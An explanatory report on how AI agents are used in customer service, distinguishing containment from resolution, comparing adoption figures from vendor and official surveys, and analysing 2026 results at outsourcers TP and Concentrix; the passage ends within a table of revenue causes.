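# AI agents in customer service and the outsourcing of call-centre work to AI vendors

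## How companies staff customer service and what an AI agent changes

Customer service is the work of helping a company's customers with problems such as a bill that looks wrong, a password that has stopped working or a parcel that never came. Each enquiry, whether by phone, chat, email or message, is called a contact. The staff and systems that answer a company's contacts form its contact centre, and a centre that mainly takes calls is a call centre. Many large companies pay outsourcers, such as Concentrix and TP (formerly Teleperformance), to answer some or all of their contacts using the outsourcers' own staff.

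Companies can now also use AI agents for customer service. An AI agent is software built on a language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, that talks to customers and can act in company systems, for example by issuing a refund. Some companies build their own, and others use one from an AI vendor, a company that sells or runs AI agents for other companies. The industry also calls its human workers "agents", so "more productive agents" in a brochure can mean people or software.

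### Menus, front line, specialists

A caller to a large company usually reaches an automated phone menu before a person. The menu, known in the industry as interactive voice response (IVR), plays a greeting and a list of options. *Improving Customer Experience in Call Centers with Intelligent Customer-Agent Pairing* (2023) describes a call centre where the caller presses a key to choose a category, chooses again from the options within it, and joins the queue for one department. Software then passes the call to a worker with the right skills.

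Call centres often organise workers into levels, with front-line staff at the bottom and specialists above. Under the rule in *Performance Evaluation of Small Call Centres in a Transient Regime* (2024), workers can answer any call at their own level or below. Specialists can therefore take simple calls, but the software sends them one only when the front-line staff are busy and enough specialists are free.

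Chat works in much the same way, with a scripted chatbot in place of the menu. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, handled chats before it brought in an AI agent in 2024. A rule-based chatbot sorted enquiries by type and passed those it could not settle to human workers. Each worker had about three chats open at a time and followed decision trees that specified which reply to send and which action to take for each problem and situation.

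All this sorting happens before anyone knows what the customer needs, so some people land in the wrong place and need a transfer. Transfer rates vary widely. *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (Ata and Kaşıkaralar, 2026) analyses records from a large US bank, where only 2.59% of the contacts that reached a worker needed a second worker. It notes that at a comparable bank, individual workers transferred between 3.8% and 36.9% of calls of a single type. Managers have traditionally treated the whole operation as a cost to hold down while meeting a service target. A typical target is to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds, which doesn't measure whether customers' problems are solved.

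A company may employ its customer service workers directly or use an outsourcer's, either in the same country or in one where labour is cheaper. An outsourcer usually charges by the hour, the minute or the contact. Taobao instead used independent gig workers, whom it paid per chat at a rate that rose or fell with a quality score.

### One lost parcel, handled twice

Take an invented but ordinary case. A customer orders a $60 kettle. The tracking page shows "delivered", and there is no kettle.

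A customer whose parcel is missing rings the shop, presses 2 for orders and 3 for deliveries, and waits. A front-line worker asks for her name and postcode, opens the order, opens the carrier's tracking page in another window and finds the procedure for missing parcels. The worker asks whether a neighbour took the parcel in and whether the address is right. The claim is valid, but front-line staff at this shop cannot refund more than $50, so the worker transfers the call to the refunds team. The customer waits again, then repeats her details and her story. The second worker approves the refund, writes a note on the order and closes the case. None of these steps took much insight, but the call went through two queues and two workers, mostly because the first worker wasn't allowed to approve the refund.

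An AI agent could handle the kettle case by following the rules for a retail refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how to grade such agents. The agent must verify the customer's identity before acting on the order. It looks up the order, reads the refund policy for that item and confirms that the customer is eligible before refunding any money. It refunds exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised, then replies to the customer, stating only what the records support. If the customer is not eligible, it must escalate by transferring the conversation to a person.

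An AI agent runs in a loop. The language model receives its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, which are functions it can call to read or change company data. It produces either a message for the customer or a request to run a tool, such as "look up the orders for this email address". Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next message or request. The loop stops when the case is finished, when the agent needs an answer from the customer, or when it hands over to staff.

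A company writes its rules into the agent's instructions. In the sample retail policy that *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) uses as a starting point, the agent must find the customer's account by email address, or by name and postcode, before it does anything else. It must refuse requests that concern any other customer. It may transfer the conversation only if it can't handle the request and the customer also asks for a person. That last rule is a strict business decision, and another shop could transfer anyone who asks for a human.

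### Chatbot, agent-assist tool, AI agent

A scripted chatbot, by contrast, matches a customer's message or button press to a reply that somebody wrote in advance. The customer with the kettle would get the tracking link, which she had already seen, and perhaps a phone number. The chatbot could not refund her unless a developer had programmed those exact steps.

With an agent-assist tool, the customer talks to a human worker, and the software suggests answers that the worker can use or ignore. Concentrix sells one called iX Hero. According to Concentrix's *2025 Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, iX Hero finds answers during the conversation, transcribes and summarises it, and coaches the worker in real time. The worker still talks to the customer and decides whether to give a refund, whereas an AI agent does both.

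A language model alone is not an AI agent. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, that handles the question "Where is my card?" The baseline version could only search a knowledge base and transfer the customer to staff, so it might have explained how card deliveries work but could not check on a particular card. Later versions could check the status of the customer's card and send a new one.

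Gupta and colleagues also distinguish an agent from a fixed workflow. In a workflow, a developer sets the steps and the branches between them. A language model may carry out some of the steps, such as working out what the customer wants, but it doesn't control their order. In an agent, the model chooses the next step each time round the loop. Suppose that halfway through the chat the customer finds the kettle behind the bins, cracked. A workflow for lost parcels has a branch for that only if a developer anticipated it. An agent can drop the non-delivery claim and read the policy on damaged goods.

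The same freedom lets the model skip a step it needs. When Nubank tried GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.1, the agent answered without looking up the customer's data until the developers explicitly instructed it to do the lookup first. In Nubank's agents, the model chooses its steps but works from a routine, which is a company's written procedure broken into ordered steps. Code enforces the sequences and compliance checks that the bank will not leave to the model.

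### Contained is not the same as resolved

A customer contact is "contained" if it ends without reaching a person, and "resolved" if it ends with the customer's problem solved. People who sell and run AI agents often use the two words interchangeably, and the kettle example shows why the difference matters.

Suppose the AI agent tells the customer that she can manage her orders in her account settings. She finds nothing there about refunds and closes the window. The contact counts as contained because no human worker handled it, even though she has neither a kettle nor a refund. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software and AI agents, gives a similar example in which a customer wants to cancel a flight for a refund, is told about account settings, and the conversation closes with nothing cancelled. If the kettle customer calls two days later, her call is a repeat contact, which means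 the same customer has returned with the same problem within a set number of days.

| What happens to the kettle customer | Contained? | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent refunds her and the money arrives | Yes | Yes |
| The AI agent points her to account settings and she gives up | Yes | No |
| The AI agent escalates and a worker refunds her | No | Yes |
| The AI agent escalates and she hangs up in the queue | No | No |

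Some cases are harder to spot. In a test dialogue from *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026), a simulated customer reports that a package went to the wrong destination in Texas. The AI agent finds the order, explains that it cannot refund to the American Express card the customer prefers, registers a return and promises an email with return instructions. If the goods, a keyboard and a kettle, really are in Texas, the customer has nothing to send back, even though the exchange looks orderly.

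Vendors differ on how to distinguish containment from resolution. *Containment Rate*, a glossary entry from another AI vendor, Cognigy, treats them as the same, defining containment as the share of interactions "fully resolved" without escalation. Ada, a competitor, objects that containment shows only that the customer stayed in the automated conversation. Zendesk has reported both since May 2026. Its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) defines a "contained" resolution as a meaningful request that the AI agent handled without human involvement or follow-up. A "verified" resolution also needs signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Zendesk bills only for verified resolutions, but its headline automated resolution rate now includes both. If 10 of 100 conversations are small talk, 40 escalate, 20 are contained and 30 are verified, the rate is 30% under the old formula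 and 50% under the new one, although the AI agent did the same work.

Under Intercom's *Fin AI Agent resolutions*, a customer who reads an answer from Fin, the company's AI agent, and leaves without asking for more help counts as an "assumed" resolution, even if she left in frustration. Intercom reverses the count if she returns to the same conversation. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a user on the company's forum pointed out that this correction misses a customer who gives up on the chat and sends an email three days later.

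Counting repeat contacts across every channel closes much of the gap between containment and resolution. CX Network's *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* suggests checking how many "contained" customers call back about the same issue within 48 or 72 hours. Alibaba uses seven days. Repeat contacts were also common in the 680,676 chats on Alibaba's Taobao that Wang and colleagues studied, nearly all of which human workers handled. Of those chats, 43% led to another contact on the same issue within the week.

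It is a mistake to treat every transfer from an AI agent to staff as a failure. On Taobao, one program detects requests beyond the AI agent's abilities, another detects signs of frustration, and a human supervisor can step in without waiting for either. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually make customers more satisfied with its AI agent by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to staff, though this lowers the automation rate. A very low escalation rate may mean that customers cannot reach a person.

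### Hiring people and hiring software

A company that hires an outsourcer is buying labour. The outsourcer recruits and manages the workers, and a service level agreement sets the quality it must maintain (*A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations*, 2022). The outsourcer Concentrix has about 455,000 staff in 74 countries, more than half of them in the Asia-Pacific region. It earns about 99% of its revenue at contract rates for staffing hours or customer transactions handled. Some contracts add a payment for meeting service levels or deduct one for missing them, and clients can typically leave with 30 to 90 days' notice. In *Outcome-based AI deals rising* (Achar, 2026), Jorge Amar, chief executive of the outsourcer TP, described the traditional pricing model as "price per call, price per ticket, price per position", though more of TP's contracts now depend on results.

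A company can outsource only some of its calls. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014) analyses a version of this in which a company decides how many of its own staff to employ before it knows how many calls will come, then sends some calls to an outside firm for a fee per call.

A company that hires an AI vendor pays to use software that talks to its customers. The company supplies the help articles, procedures and connections to its order and payment systems, and sets the rules for escalation. Vendors often charge by result instead of by the hour. Intercom charges for outcomes, mainly resolutions as it defines them, so the shop could be charged for the customer who gave up on her kettle as if her problem had been solved.

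The client also has to keep staff to take over when the AI agent can't resolve a problem. An outsourcer's worker can turn to a supervisor in the same building, but Fin passes the customer back to the client's own team. These contacts are likely to be the difficult ones. Concentrix already reports that, as automation takes the simpler enquiries, the calls and chats left for its staff are becoming more complex and taking longer, which makes each one more expensive for a client that pays by the hour.

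One supplier can also provide both kinds of outsourcing. Concentrix sells AI self-service alongside its staff, so a client could have Concentrix software answer first and Concentrix workers take the escalations. If Concentrix bills for those workers by the hour, it earns more each time its software fails to resolve a request.

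## How much customer contact AI agents now handle

Published figures on AI in customer service range from about 2% to 98% of businesses. Most are defensible because they measure different things. But an accurate figure about companies is misleading when someone quotes it as if it described customers' calls and chats.

### Four quantities behind one percentage

Claims about adoption can refer to the share of companies that use any AI in customer service, including tools that assist human agents but that customers never see, or to the share that use AI agents. They can also refer to the share of customer contacts that AI agents take, or the share they resolve without a person.

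A hypothetical retailer with 1,000 contacts a day shows how much these measures can differ. Its staff answer 600 phone calls and its AI agent answers 400 chats. The agent escalates 120 of the chats and finishes the other 280 alone, solving the customer's problem in 200 of them. It therefore takes 40% of the retailer's contacts, contains 70% of its chats (28% of all contacts) and resolves 50% of its chats (20% of all contacts). A survey would count this retailer as one user of AI agents, the same as a rival trying an agent on ten chats a day. The vendor could correctly advertise 70% while the retailer's finance director, using the same data, correctly budgets for 20%.

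Judging a claim requires knowing what the company counted, what total it divided by, what period it covered, and who paid for the counting. The total causes the most trouble, because "60% of routine requests" and "60% of requests" look much alike in a headline, and the company publishing the figure decides which requests are routine.

### Surveys of service departments

Salesforce, which sells customer-service software and AI agents, paid for the largest of the 2026 surveys. In its *State of Service*, 85% of service professionals said their organisation used some form of AI, and 66% said it used AI agents, up from 39% a year earlier. The survey ran in March and April 2026 with 3,075 respondents in 13 countries. They came from an outside panel and did not know that Salesforce had commissioned the questions, which is better practice than a vendor polling its own customers.

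The 66% can include companies whose AI agents never talk to customers, because Salesforce defines agentic AI loosely, as autonomous systems that take action and support complex service work. An agent that sorts incoming cases for staff would count. Of the companies with AI agents, 77% use them both to support staff and to serve customers, so the share with an agent that serves customers is between 51% and 66%. The figure may also be inaccurate because about two in five respondents were front-line workers, who may not know what their employer has bought. Respondents may also be optimistic about AI in general. In the survey, 65% said their customers fully trust it, while Metrigy, a research firm that Salesforce cites, found that fewer than 44% of consumers trust AI to handle their customer service needs.

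A second vendor survey found a similar share of companies using AI agents. For *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience* (2026), the contact-centre software company Talkdesk hired the research firm NewtonX to survey 252 people at director level or above in mid-sized and large companies. Of their organisations, 98% had deployed AI somewhere in the "customer journey", a phrase that could cover almost any software used in dealing with customers, and 64% used specialised AI agents. Only 15% combined agents with what Talkdesk calls cross-departmental orchestration, which means connecting agents, staff, data and procedures across departments so that a request is carried out in full. In the case of the missing kettle, the agent would need access to the carrier's records and the payment system as well as the order. Talkdesk sells this kind of connection, so it had a commercial reason to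 present the other 85% as falling short.

Other surveys give somewhat lower figures. SalesTechStar's *Over 50% of Brands Have Adopted Agentic AI* reports research by Infobip, a communications software company, which found that 53% of enterprises worldwide and 44% in Europe use AI agents, though seldom for difficult or high-value customer interactions. Futurum Group's *Has Agentic AI in Customer Service Finally Delivered on Its Promise?* cites the analyst firm's own survey of 820 decision-makers, in which 56% named customer support as a use of generative AI, which includes tools that assist human agents.

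Roland Berger's *AI in customer service* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using AI in customer service fell from 95% to 54% in a year. The consultancy surveyed more than 550 senior decision-makers in five industries with the research firm Potloc. Two in five companies are unlikely to have stopped using AI. Roland Berger's explanation is that respondents now have a more precise idea of what AI in customer service means, though a change in the mix of respondents could also have contributed. If Roland Berger is right, the 95% figure was high mostly because respondents interpreted the question broadly, and the same may be true of the 98% in Talkdesk's survey. The main uses were agent-assist tools, conversational interfaces and automatic status updates. Roland Berger describes service that runs from start to finish without a person as limited in scale and not yet proven more broadly.

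### Official statistics, and why they are so much lower

Government surveys cover a wider range of businesses and produce far smaller numbers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026. About 18% used AI in at least one business function. The survey asked about 15 functions, including customer service (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Among businesses using AI, the most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Customer service was therefore at 41% or lower, which implies that at most about 7% of US businesses use AI for it.

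According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of Canadian businesses had used AI in the previous 12 months, three times the share two years earlier, and 28.2% of those used virtual agents or chatbots. That means about 5% of all businesses used virtual agents or chatbots, compared with about 14% of businesses with 100 or more employees. A separate survey for Canada's Privacy Commissioner, reported by the Western Standard, found that 16% of businesses used AI and 15% of those used it for customer service, or about 2% of all businesses. In the European Union, one business in five used AI in 2025, with national shares ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

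Much of the gap between 2% and 98% comes from who was surveyed. Most employers are small, and a bakery with four staff has no contact centre to automate. The Census Bureau and Statistics Canada include such businesses, while Talkdesk and Roland Berger surveyed senior people who already run or influence customer service.

The surveys also weight firms differently. A Federal Reserve (2026) note on AI adoption compares the 18% from the Census data with an estimate of about 78% from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which weights each firm by its number of employees, so large firms count for more. Weighting explains only part of the difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* applies employment weights to the Census data and gets 32%, which leaves 46 percentage points due to other differences between the surveys.

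One of those differences is likely to be wording. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in producing goods or services. It then began asking whether a business had used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks, a question reproduced in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Measured adoption nearly doubled, to 18%. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that the old question could miss AI in finance, sales and customer service, because people in those jobs don't produce the goods. Statistics Canada still asks about producing goods or delivering services, but over 12 months instead of two weeks. The narrower wording lowers its figure and the longer period raises it, so the US figure of 18% and the Canadian figure of 19.2% are close partly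 by luck.

Low response rates can also distort the official figures, because businesses interested in AI may be more likely to reply. Only about one in ten US businesses responded, compared with 44% in Canada.

Firms that use AI also differ in how much they use it. PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users* reports European Central Bank research in which 70% of firms surveyed used AI but only 7% used it intensively. A company where only one team uses AI heavily would count toward the 70% but not the 7%.

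For a large company comparing itself with its peers, the two-thirds figure from the Salesforce and Talkdesk surveys is more useful than the Census Bureau's 18%. The surveys' figure is best read as the share of large service departments that have an AI agent somewhere, and it doesn't measure how many customers the agent serves.

### From companies to contacts

Surveys that ask about contacts are rarer and less reliable. Salesforce reports that AI works autonomously in 40% of the cases it helps resolve. If AI helped resolve half of a company's cases, it would handle 20% of all cases autonomously. The 40% figure comes from respondents' answers, not from system records.

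Talkdesk surveyed 252 organisations and classed the 15% with agents connected across departments, about 38 companies, as "leading organisations". Of these, 38%, or about 14, said they resolve more than 40% of customer issues without a person. None in the least advanced group reached that level. The respondents were again estimating, and only 5% of all organisations in the survey could quantify AI's effect on their business results.

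System records are better evidence than estimates, and Salesforce (2026) has published some from Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. Between February 2025 and April 2026, agents escalated 32% of customer service chats to a person. Salesforce concludes that they solved seven in ten, but it measured containment, the share of chats not escalated (68%), whether or not the problem was solved. The data cover only businesses that had agents running in every month of the period, so they leave out companies that tried an agent and dropped it. The 68% is also a share of only the chats that reached an agent, so a company could match it while its staff still answered every phone call.

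Customer surveys offer a rough check on how much companies use AI agents. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises companies on technology, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March. Their use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022, while their use of outside tools such as ChatGPT for service problems had nearly doubled in a year. The flat use of company chatbots seems at odds with the rise from 39% to 66% in organisations using AI agents. Both can be true if companies have mostly replaced old chatbots with agents, or are using agents behind the scenes or on the phone, where customers may not call them chatbots. When Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May, they named live chat and phone as their most valuable channels, even though their spending on AI had risen 38% while their total budgets grew 2%.

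### What named organisations report

The best-documented figures on automated calls come from the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays state pensions and disability benefits. The SSA Office of the Inspector General checked the agency's figures for its national phone line against the underlying call data. According to the office's report, *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), the line received about 94 million calls in the year to September 2025. Automation handled 37% of them and staff handled 35%. Callers abandoned 25%, and 3% got a busy signal.

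The audited 37% figure for "automation" includes calls handled by the agency's automated phone menu, where callers can request a replacement Medicare card, as well as by a newer AI chatbot that answers 74 common questions, so the AI's own share is smaller. A call counts as "handled" if the system served the caller without passing the call to an employee. This measures containment, and the agency has no comparable resolution figure for these calls. In the agency's post-call survey, 87% of respondents said the first contact had settled their issue, but callers who dealt only with the automated service never get that survey.

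The agency also overcounted calls until April 2025 because it counted each response in the automated system instead of each call. Someone who asked about a replacement card and then about an office location was counted twice. The auditors say that the agency reported these counts accurately from May to September, but the counts for the first seven months of the year, and therefore some of the 37%, are in doubt.

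The share of calls that automation handles depends heavily on which total is used. Automation handled 35 million calls, which is 37% of all calls received but 51% of the 68 million the agency served. The agency's monthly figures also vary. In July 2025 it put the bot's share at nearly 41% of calls, KFF Health News reported. In September, by the agency's count in an AARP article, automation handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls, or 31%. The 5.1 million matches the audit's total of callers served that month, so the September share should be compared with 51%, not 37%. Corrected counting may explain part of the drop, and so may staffing. From July the agency moved about 1,000 field-office employees a day onto the phones, so more callers could reach a person.

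Companies publish less, and much of it appears on the pages of the vendor that sold them the agent. Salesforce says its agent handles 60% of routine support requests at peak times for Pandora, the jewellery brand. Smarsh, a software company, told Salesforce that its agents deflect, or contain, nearly 68% of calls to its support portal. Talkdesk's *No plan B* reports that agents handle 45% of call volume at Evara, a health centre.

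| Organisation | Share | Out of what | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security, year to September 2025 | 37% | All calls received, including abandoned ones | Audited (SSA Office of the Inspector General) |
| US Social Security, July 2025 | Nearly 41% | Calls, total not defined | Agency statement (KFF Health News) |
| US Social Security, September 2025 | About 31% | Calls served | Agency statement (AARP) |
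| Pandora, 2026 | 60% | Routine requests at peak times | Vendor's page (Salesforce) |
| Smarsh, 2026 | Nearly 68% | Calls to the support portal | Customer quoted by vendor (Salesforce) |
| Evara, undated | 45% | Call volume | Vendor's page (Talkdesk) |

None of these figures is the share of contacts resolved. They are also selected successes, since a vendor has no reason to feature a customer whose agent handles few contacts. They are evidence of what some organisations have achieved with some kinds of contact, but not of the average.

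Many company announcements don't give the share of customer contacts that AI handles. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) is about how long human advisers take to serve customers. To issue a discount code, an adviser now types a request instead of clicking through some 15 screens. Salesforce describes AI agents at PenFed, an American credit union, that check balances and loan applications and transfer money, but it doesn't say how many members' enquiries they handle. It also reports that agents' output at travel companies grew sevenfold in 14 months. That figure counts each task an agent completes, so one conversation with several look-ups can count several times.

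### Where the forecasts stand

Gartner (2022) forecast that by 2026 AI would automate one in ten interactions that contact-centre staff would otherwise handle, up from an estimated 1.6%, and that this would save $80 billion in labour costs in 2026. Although 2026 is nearly over, both predictions are hard to check, partly because Gartner counted an interaction as automated if AI handled "all or part" of it. A call would count, for example, if an AI agent took the caller's name and policy number before a person picked up.

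The first half of Gartner's prediction has probably come true on that loose reading, because many large service departments now run AI agents. It remains unproven on a strict reading, which counts only contacts handled with no person involved. Some organisations have far exceeded 10%, but nobody has measured the share across the roughly 17 million contact-centre workers Gartner had in mind.

The $80 billion in savings that Gartner expected looks doubtful. It works out to about $4,700 for each of 17 million workers. If it came only from automating one interaction in ten, the average worker would have to cost around $47,000 a year, which is implausible when so many of them work in India and the Philippines. Gartner expected some of the savings to come from partial automation, which it thought could cut the time on a call by up to a third. But its research this year found that only 24% of service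 leaders could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI, and in another Gartner (2026) survey only 31% had made or planned front-line layoffs because of AI.

Gartner's next forecast was much bolder. In March 2025 the firm predicted that by 2029 AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without a person and cut operating costs by 30%, according to Maven AGI's *What’s Changed One Year Since Gartner’s “80% AI Resolution” Prediction* (2026). The word "common" matters, as "routine" does in Pandora's 60%, because a company could meet the forecast for parcel tracking and password resets while staff still handled most of its contact, measured in working hours. The nearest published figure, the 68% of Agentforce chats that did not escalate, measures containment and leaves out every contact that never reached an AI agent. The forecast has three years to run, and the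 published data can't show whether it is on course.

Gartner has also predicted that no Fortune 500 company will have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. This is compatible with the 80% prediction and much more likely to come true, since a company that keeps even one human team for complaints has not fully eliminated human service.

People who run customer service are divided about automation. In Talkdesk's survey, 83% of organisations expected the share of issues resolved without a person to rise over the next two years. In Roland Berger's survey, far fewer respondents than a year earlier planned large-scale automation, and many more were interested in bringing customer service back in-house.

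## What has happened to outsourcers and call-centre jobs

Outsourcers earn most of their money from people who answer customer contacts, so their accounts can be used to check claims about AI agents without relying on vendors or surveys. Job counts can be used the same way. Both show a slowdown in 2026 but no collapse, and AI is only one of the causes.

### How much customer service companies outsource

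There is no reliable figure for the share of large companies' customer service that outsourcers handle, or for how that share divides between human outsourcers and AI vendors. In the early 2020s, before AI agents were widely used, industry analysts roughly estimated that outsourcers accounted for between a quarter and a third of the world's spending on contact centres, and companies' own teams for the rest.

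Those estimates measure spending by companies of every size. Outsourcers often use cheaper labour, so their share of contacts is probably larger than their share of spending. If an outsourced contact cost half as much as an in-house one, outsourcers with 25% of the spending would answer 40% of the contacts.

AI vendors make the outsourced share of spending harder to measure. A company may record an AI vendor's fee as software spending, even if the software replaced an outsourcer's staff. An outsourcer that sells both AI and call-centre labour counts them in the same revenue total. The outsourced share can therefore rise, fall or stay the same as work moves from people to software.

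The research firm Cavell expects the number of human contact-centre workers worldwide to grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million by 2029, according to Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). Cavell also estimates that there would be about 1.9 million more jobs without automation. Automation would therefore remove more than half of the growth and about a tenth of the jobs that would otherwise exist in 2029. The forecast combines in-house and outsourced workers, and it depends on assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI.

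### TP's losses came mostly from content moderation

TP (Teleperformance) and Concentrix are the two largest outsourcers of customer service, each with revenue of roughly $10 billion a year or more. According to Teleperformance's *2026 first half results* (2026), TP's revenue fell 4.5% to €4.88 billion in the first half of 2026. Exchange rates, rather than AI, accounted for €165 million of the €233 million drop. Like-for-like revenue, which excludes the effects of exchange rates and of buying or selling businesses, fell 1.7%.

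The like-for-like decline came from TP's Trust & Safety business, whose staff check posts, pictures and videos for online platforms and remove whatever breaks the rules. Excluding that business, the group's revenue grew 1.7%. TP blames stronger competition and automation, which left its staff less material to check. If Trust & Safety brought in a tenth of the group's revenue a year earlier, it must have shrunk by about a third to cause a decline of that size.

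This is the clearest case in TP's accounts of AI taking work from an outsourcer, but it involves content moderation, not customer service. A moderator judges one item at a time against written rules, with no customer waiting, which probably makes the work easier to automate than phone calls. Customer care, TP's largest line of business in both of its main regions, grew by a low single-digit percentage in both quarters.

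That growth is weaker evidence than it looks because it is in revenue, not in the number of contacts handled. TP also reports strong wage inflation across Latin America, and an outsourcer that passes higher wages on to its clients can earn more while answering fewer calls.

Offshoring, or moving work to a country where labour is cheaper, distorts the figures in the other direction. If a client moves 100 jobs from a site that charges $30 an hour to one that charges $15, the outsourcer loses half of that revenue even though the same number of people answer the same number of calls. In Teleperformance's *First-quarter 2026 revenue* (2026), the company named offshoring and geopolitical turmoil, which had slowed new contracts, as causes of its weak start to the year. Its first-half results again describe offshoring as accelerating.

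TP's third quarter was no better. ABC Bourse's *Après un été délicat, TP anticipe désormais un recul de ses ventes* (2026) reports revenue of €2.53 billion for July to September, up 1% as reported but down 1.2% like-for-like. The brokerage TP ICAP Midcap had expected a like-for-like fall of 0.5%.

TP also lowered its forecast for the full year. It had expected like-for-like revenue to stay flat or grow by up to 2%, and it now expects a fall of 1.5% to 2.5%. It attributed the change to a less favourable market than it had anticipated and a faster decline in Trust & Safety. Revenue fell 2.2%, 1.2% and 1.2% in the first three quarters, so if the quarters are of similar size, the new forecast implies a fall of about 1.4% to 5.4% in the fourth.

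TP's shares fell about 16% on 6 November, the day after the announcement (ABC Bourse, *TP avertit sur son chiffre d'affaires de 2026, l'action s'effondre*, 2026). The fall reflects investors' fears about the coming years more than what happened over the summer. TP also became less certain about its longer-term prospects. In July it was still aiming for annual growth of 4% to 6% in 2028, but in November it said it would update its 2028 targets in the first half of 2027.

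Customer care does not seem to be behind the third-quarter decline either. ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026) calculates that revenue excluding Trust & Safety rose 2%. TP had about 1,400 AI projects at the end of September, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and over 35% of its clients used at least one of its AI products. TP has not said how much revenue these projects bring in, and the 35% figure does not show what share of customer contacts involve AI.

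TP is also using AI to cut costs in its own organisation. In the first half of 2026 it booked €109 million of restructuring costs for a programme of AI and efficiency measures. It expects the programme to save between €150 million and €170 million a year, mainly by cutting overheads and administrative costs outside the call centres. Those savings explain how TP kept its profit margin at 13.6% while revenue fell.

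### Concentrix and its clients' budgets

Concentrix has cut its revenue forecast at least twice in 2026. The Manila Times (2026) reported the first cut, from $10.04–10.18 billion to $9.93–10.03 billion. Chief executive Chris Caldwell attributed it to clients under financial pressure, whose lower spending would take nearly 2% off the outlook for the rest of the year.

Caldwell added that tight budgets had also increased demand for automation and offshoring. This makes the causes hard to separate. A client that needs to save money may buy fewer hours of human work, move the rest abroad and install an AI agent, all in the same contract renewal. The client could then truthfully attribute the outsourcer's lost revenue to either budget cuts or automation.

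When Concentrix announced the first cut in June, it had not yet begun to shrink. Concentrix (2026) reported revenue of $2.46 billion for the three months to May, up 1.9%, or 0.6% without the help of exchange rates. The results varied widely by type of client:

| Clients' industry | Change in Concentrix's revenue, three months to May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banking, financial services and insurance | +13% |
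| Retail, travel and e-commerce | +10% |
| Communications and media | 0% |
| Technology and consumer electronics | −6% |
| Healthcare | −14% |

Concentrix's retail revenue grew, even though many shoppers' questions are about deliveries and refunds, which should be among the simplest for AI agents to handle. New contracts could be hiding losses from existing ones, however, and the figures include more than customer service. Revenue from technology clients fell, which would fit with companies familiar with AI adopting it first, rather than those with the simplest enquiries, but Concentrix did not give that explanation.

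In the next quarter, Concentrix's total revenue fell 1.2% to $2.45 billion. According to StockStory's *CNXC Q3 Deep Dive* (2026), its managers blamed faster offshoring and cuts to customer support contracts by "hyperscale" clients, the very largest technology companies. They described the problem as confined to a few clients and expected it to fade during 2027. They did not say whether those clients were replacing people with AI.

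Concentrix forecast revenue of about $2.44 billion for the final quarter. Added to revenue from the first nine months, that makes about $9.85 billion for the year, below the range the company gave in June.

On the same day, Concentrix reported that more than half of its revenue came from lines of business launched in the past three years, and that these were growing 30% a year. The new lines include services that people perform, so not all of this revenue comes from AI. If the new lines grew 30% while total revenue fell 1.2%, revenue from the older lines must have fallen by about a fifth in a year. Some of that drop probably came from existing clients replacing an old service with a new one, since more than 90% of Concentrix's 100 largest clients have bought one of the new services since early 2023. Even so, the old business of supplying people by the hour is shrinking much faster than the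 company's total revenue.

Concentrix also wrote off $1.05 billion of goodwill, which produced an operating loss of $910 million (Rich, 2026, *Concentrix posts quarterly loss after goodwill charge*). Goodwill is the part of an acquired company's price that exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. The write-off, which used no cash and does not measure lost calls, means that Concentrix now expects less from businesses it bought. Investors had already reached a similar view. StockStory put the company's market value at $1.52 billion, compared with $2.7 billion of shareholders' equity on its books at the end of May.

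TP's shares fell 6.5% on 30 September after its competitor Concentrix lowered its outlook, according to ABC Bourse's *TP est plombé par l'abaissement de perspectives de son concurrent Concentrix* (2026). Investors seem to think both companies' prospects depend on whether people will go on answering calls.

Some outsourcers disappointed, but TaskUs (2026), a smaller American company, reported third-quarter revenue of $314.7 million, above the top of its own forecast. A company can beat its forecast without growing quickly, and TaskUs also moderates content and prepares data for AI developers, so this result doesn't show what is happening to customer service alone.

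### Which losses come from AI

The companies' own explanations allow a partial breakdown of what moved their revenue in 2026.

| Cause | TP | Concentrix |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | Took €165 million off first-half revenue | Added 1.3 percentage points to growth in the three months to May |
| Offshoring | A cause of weak revenue, with no amount given | A cause of weak revenue, with no amount given |
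| Clients' budgets | Part of a worse market than expected, with no amount given | Nearly 2% off the outlook in June |
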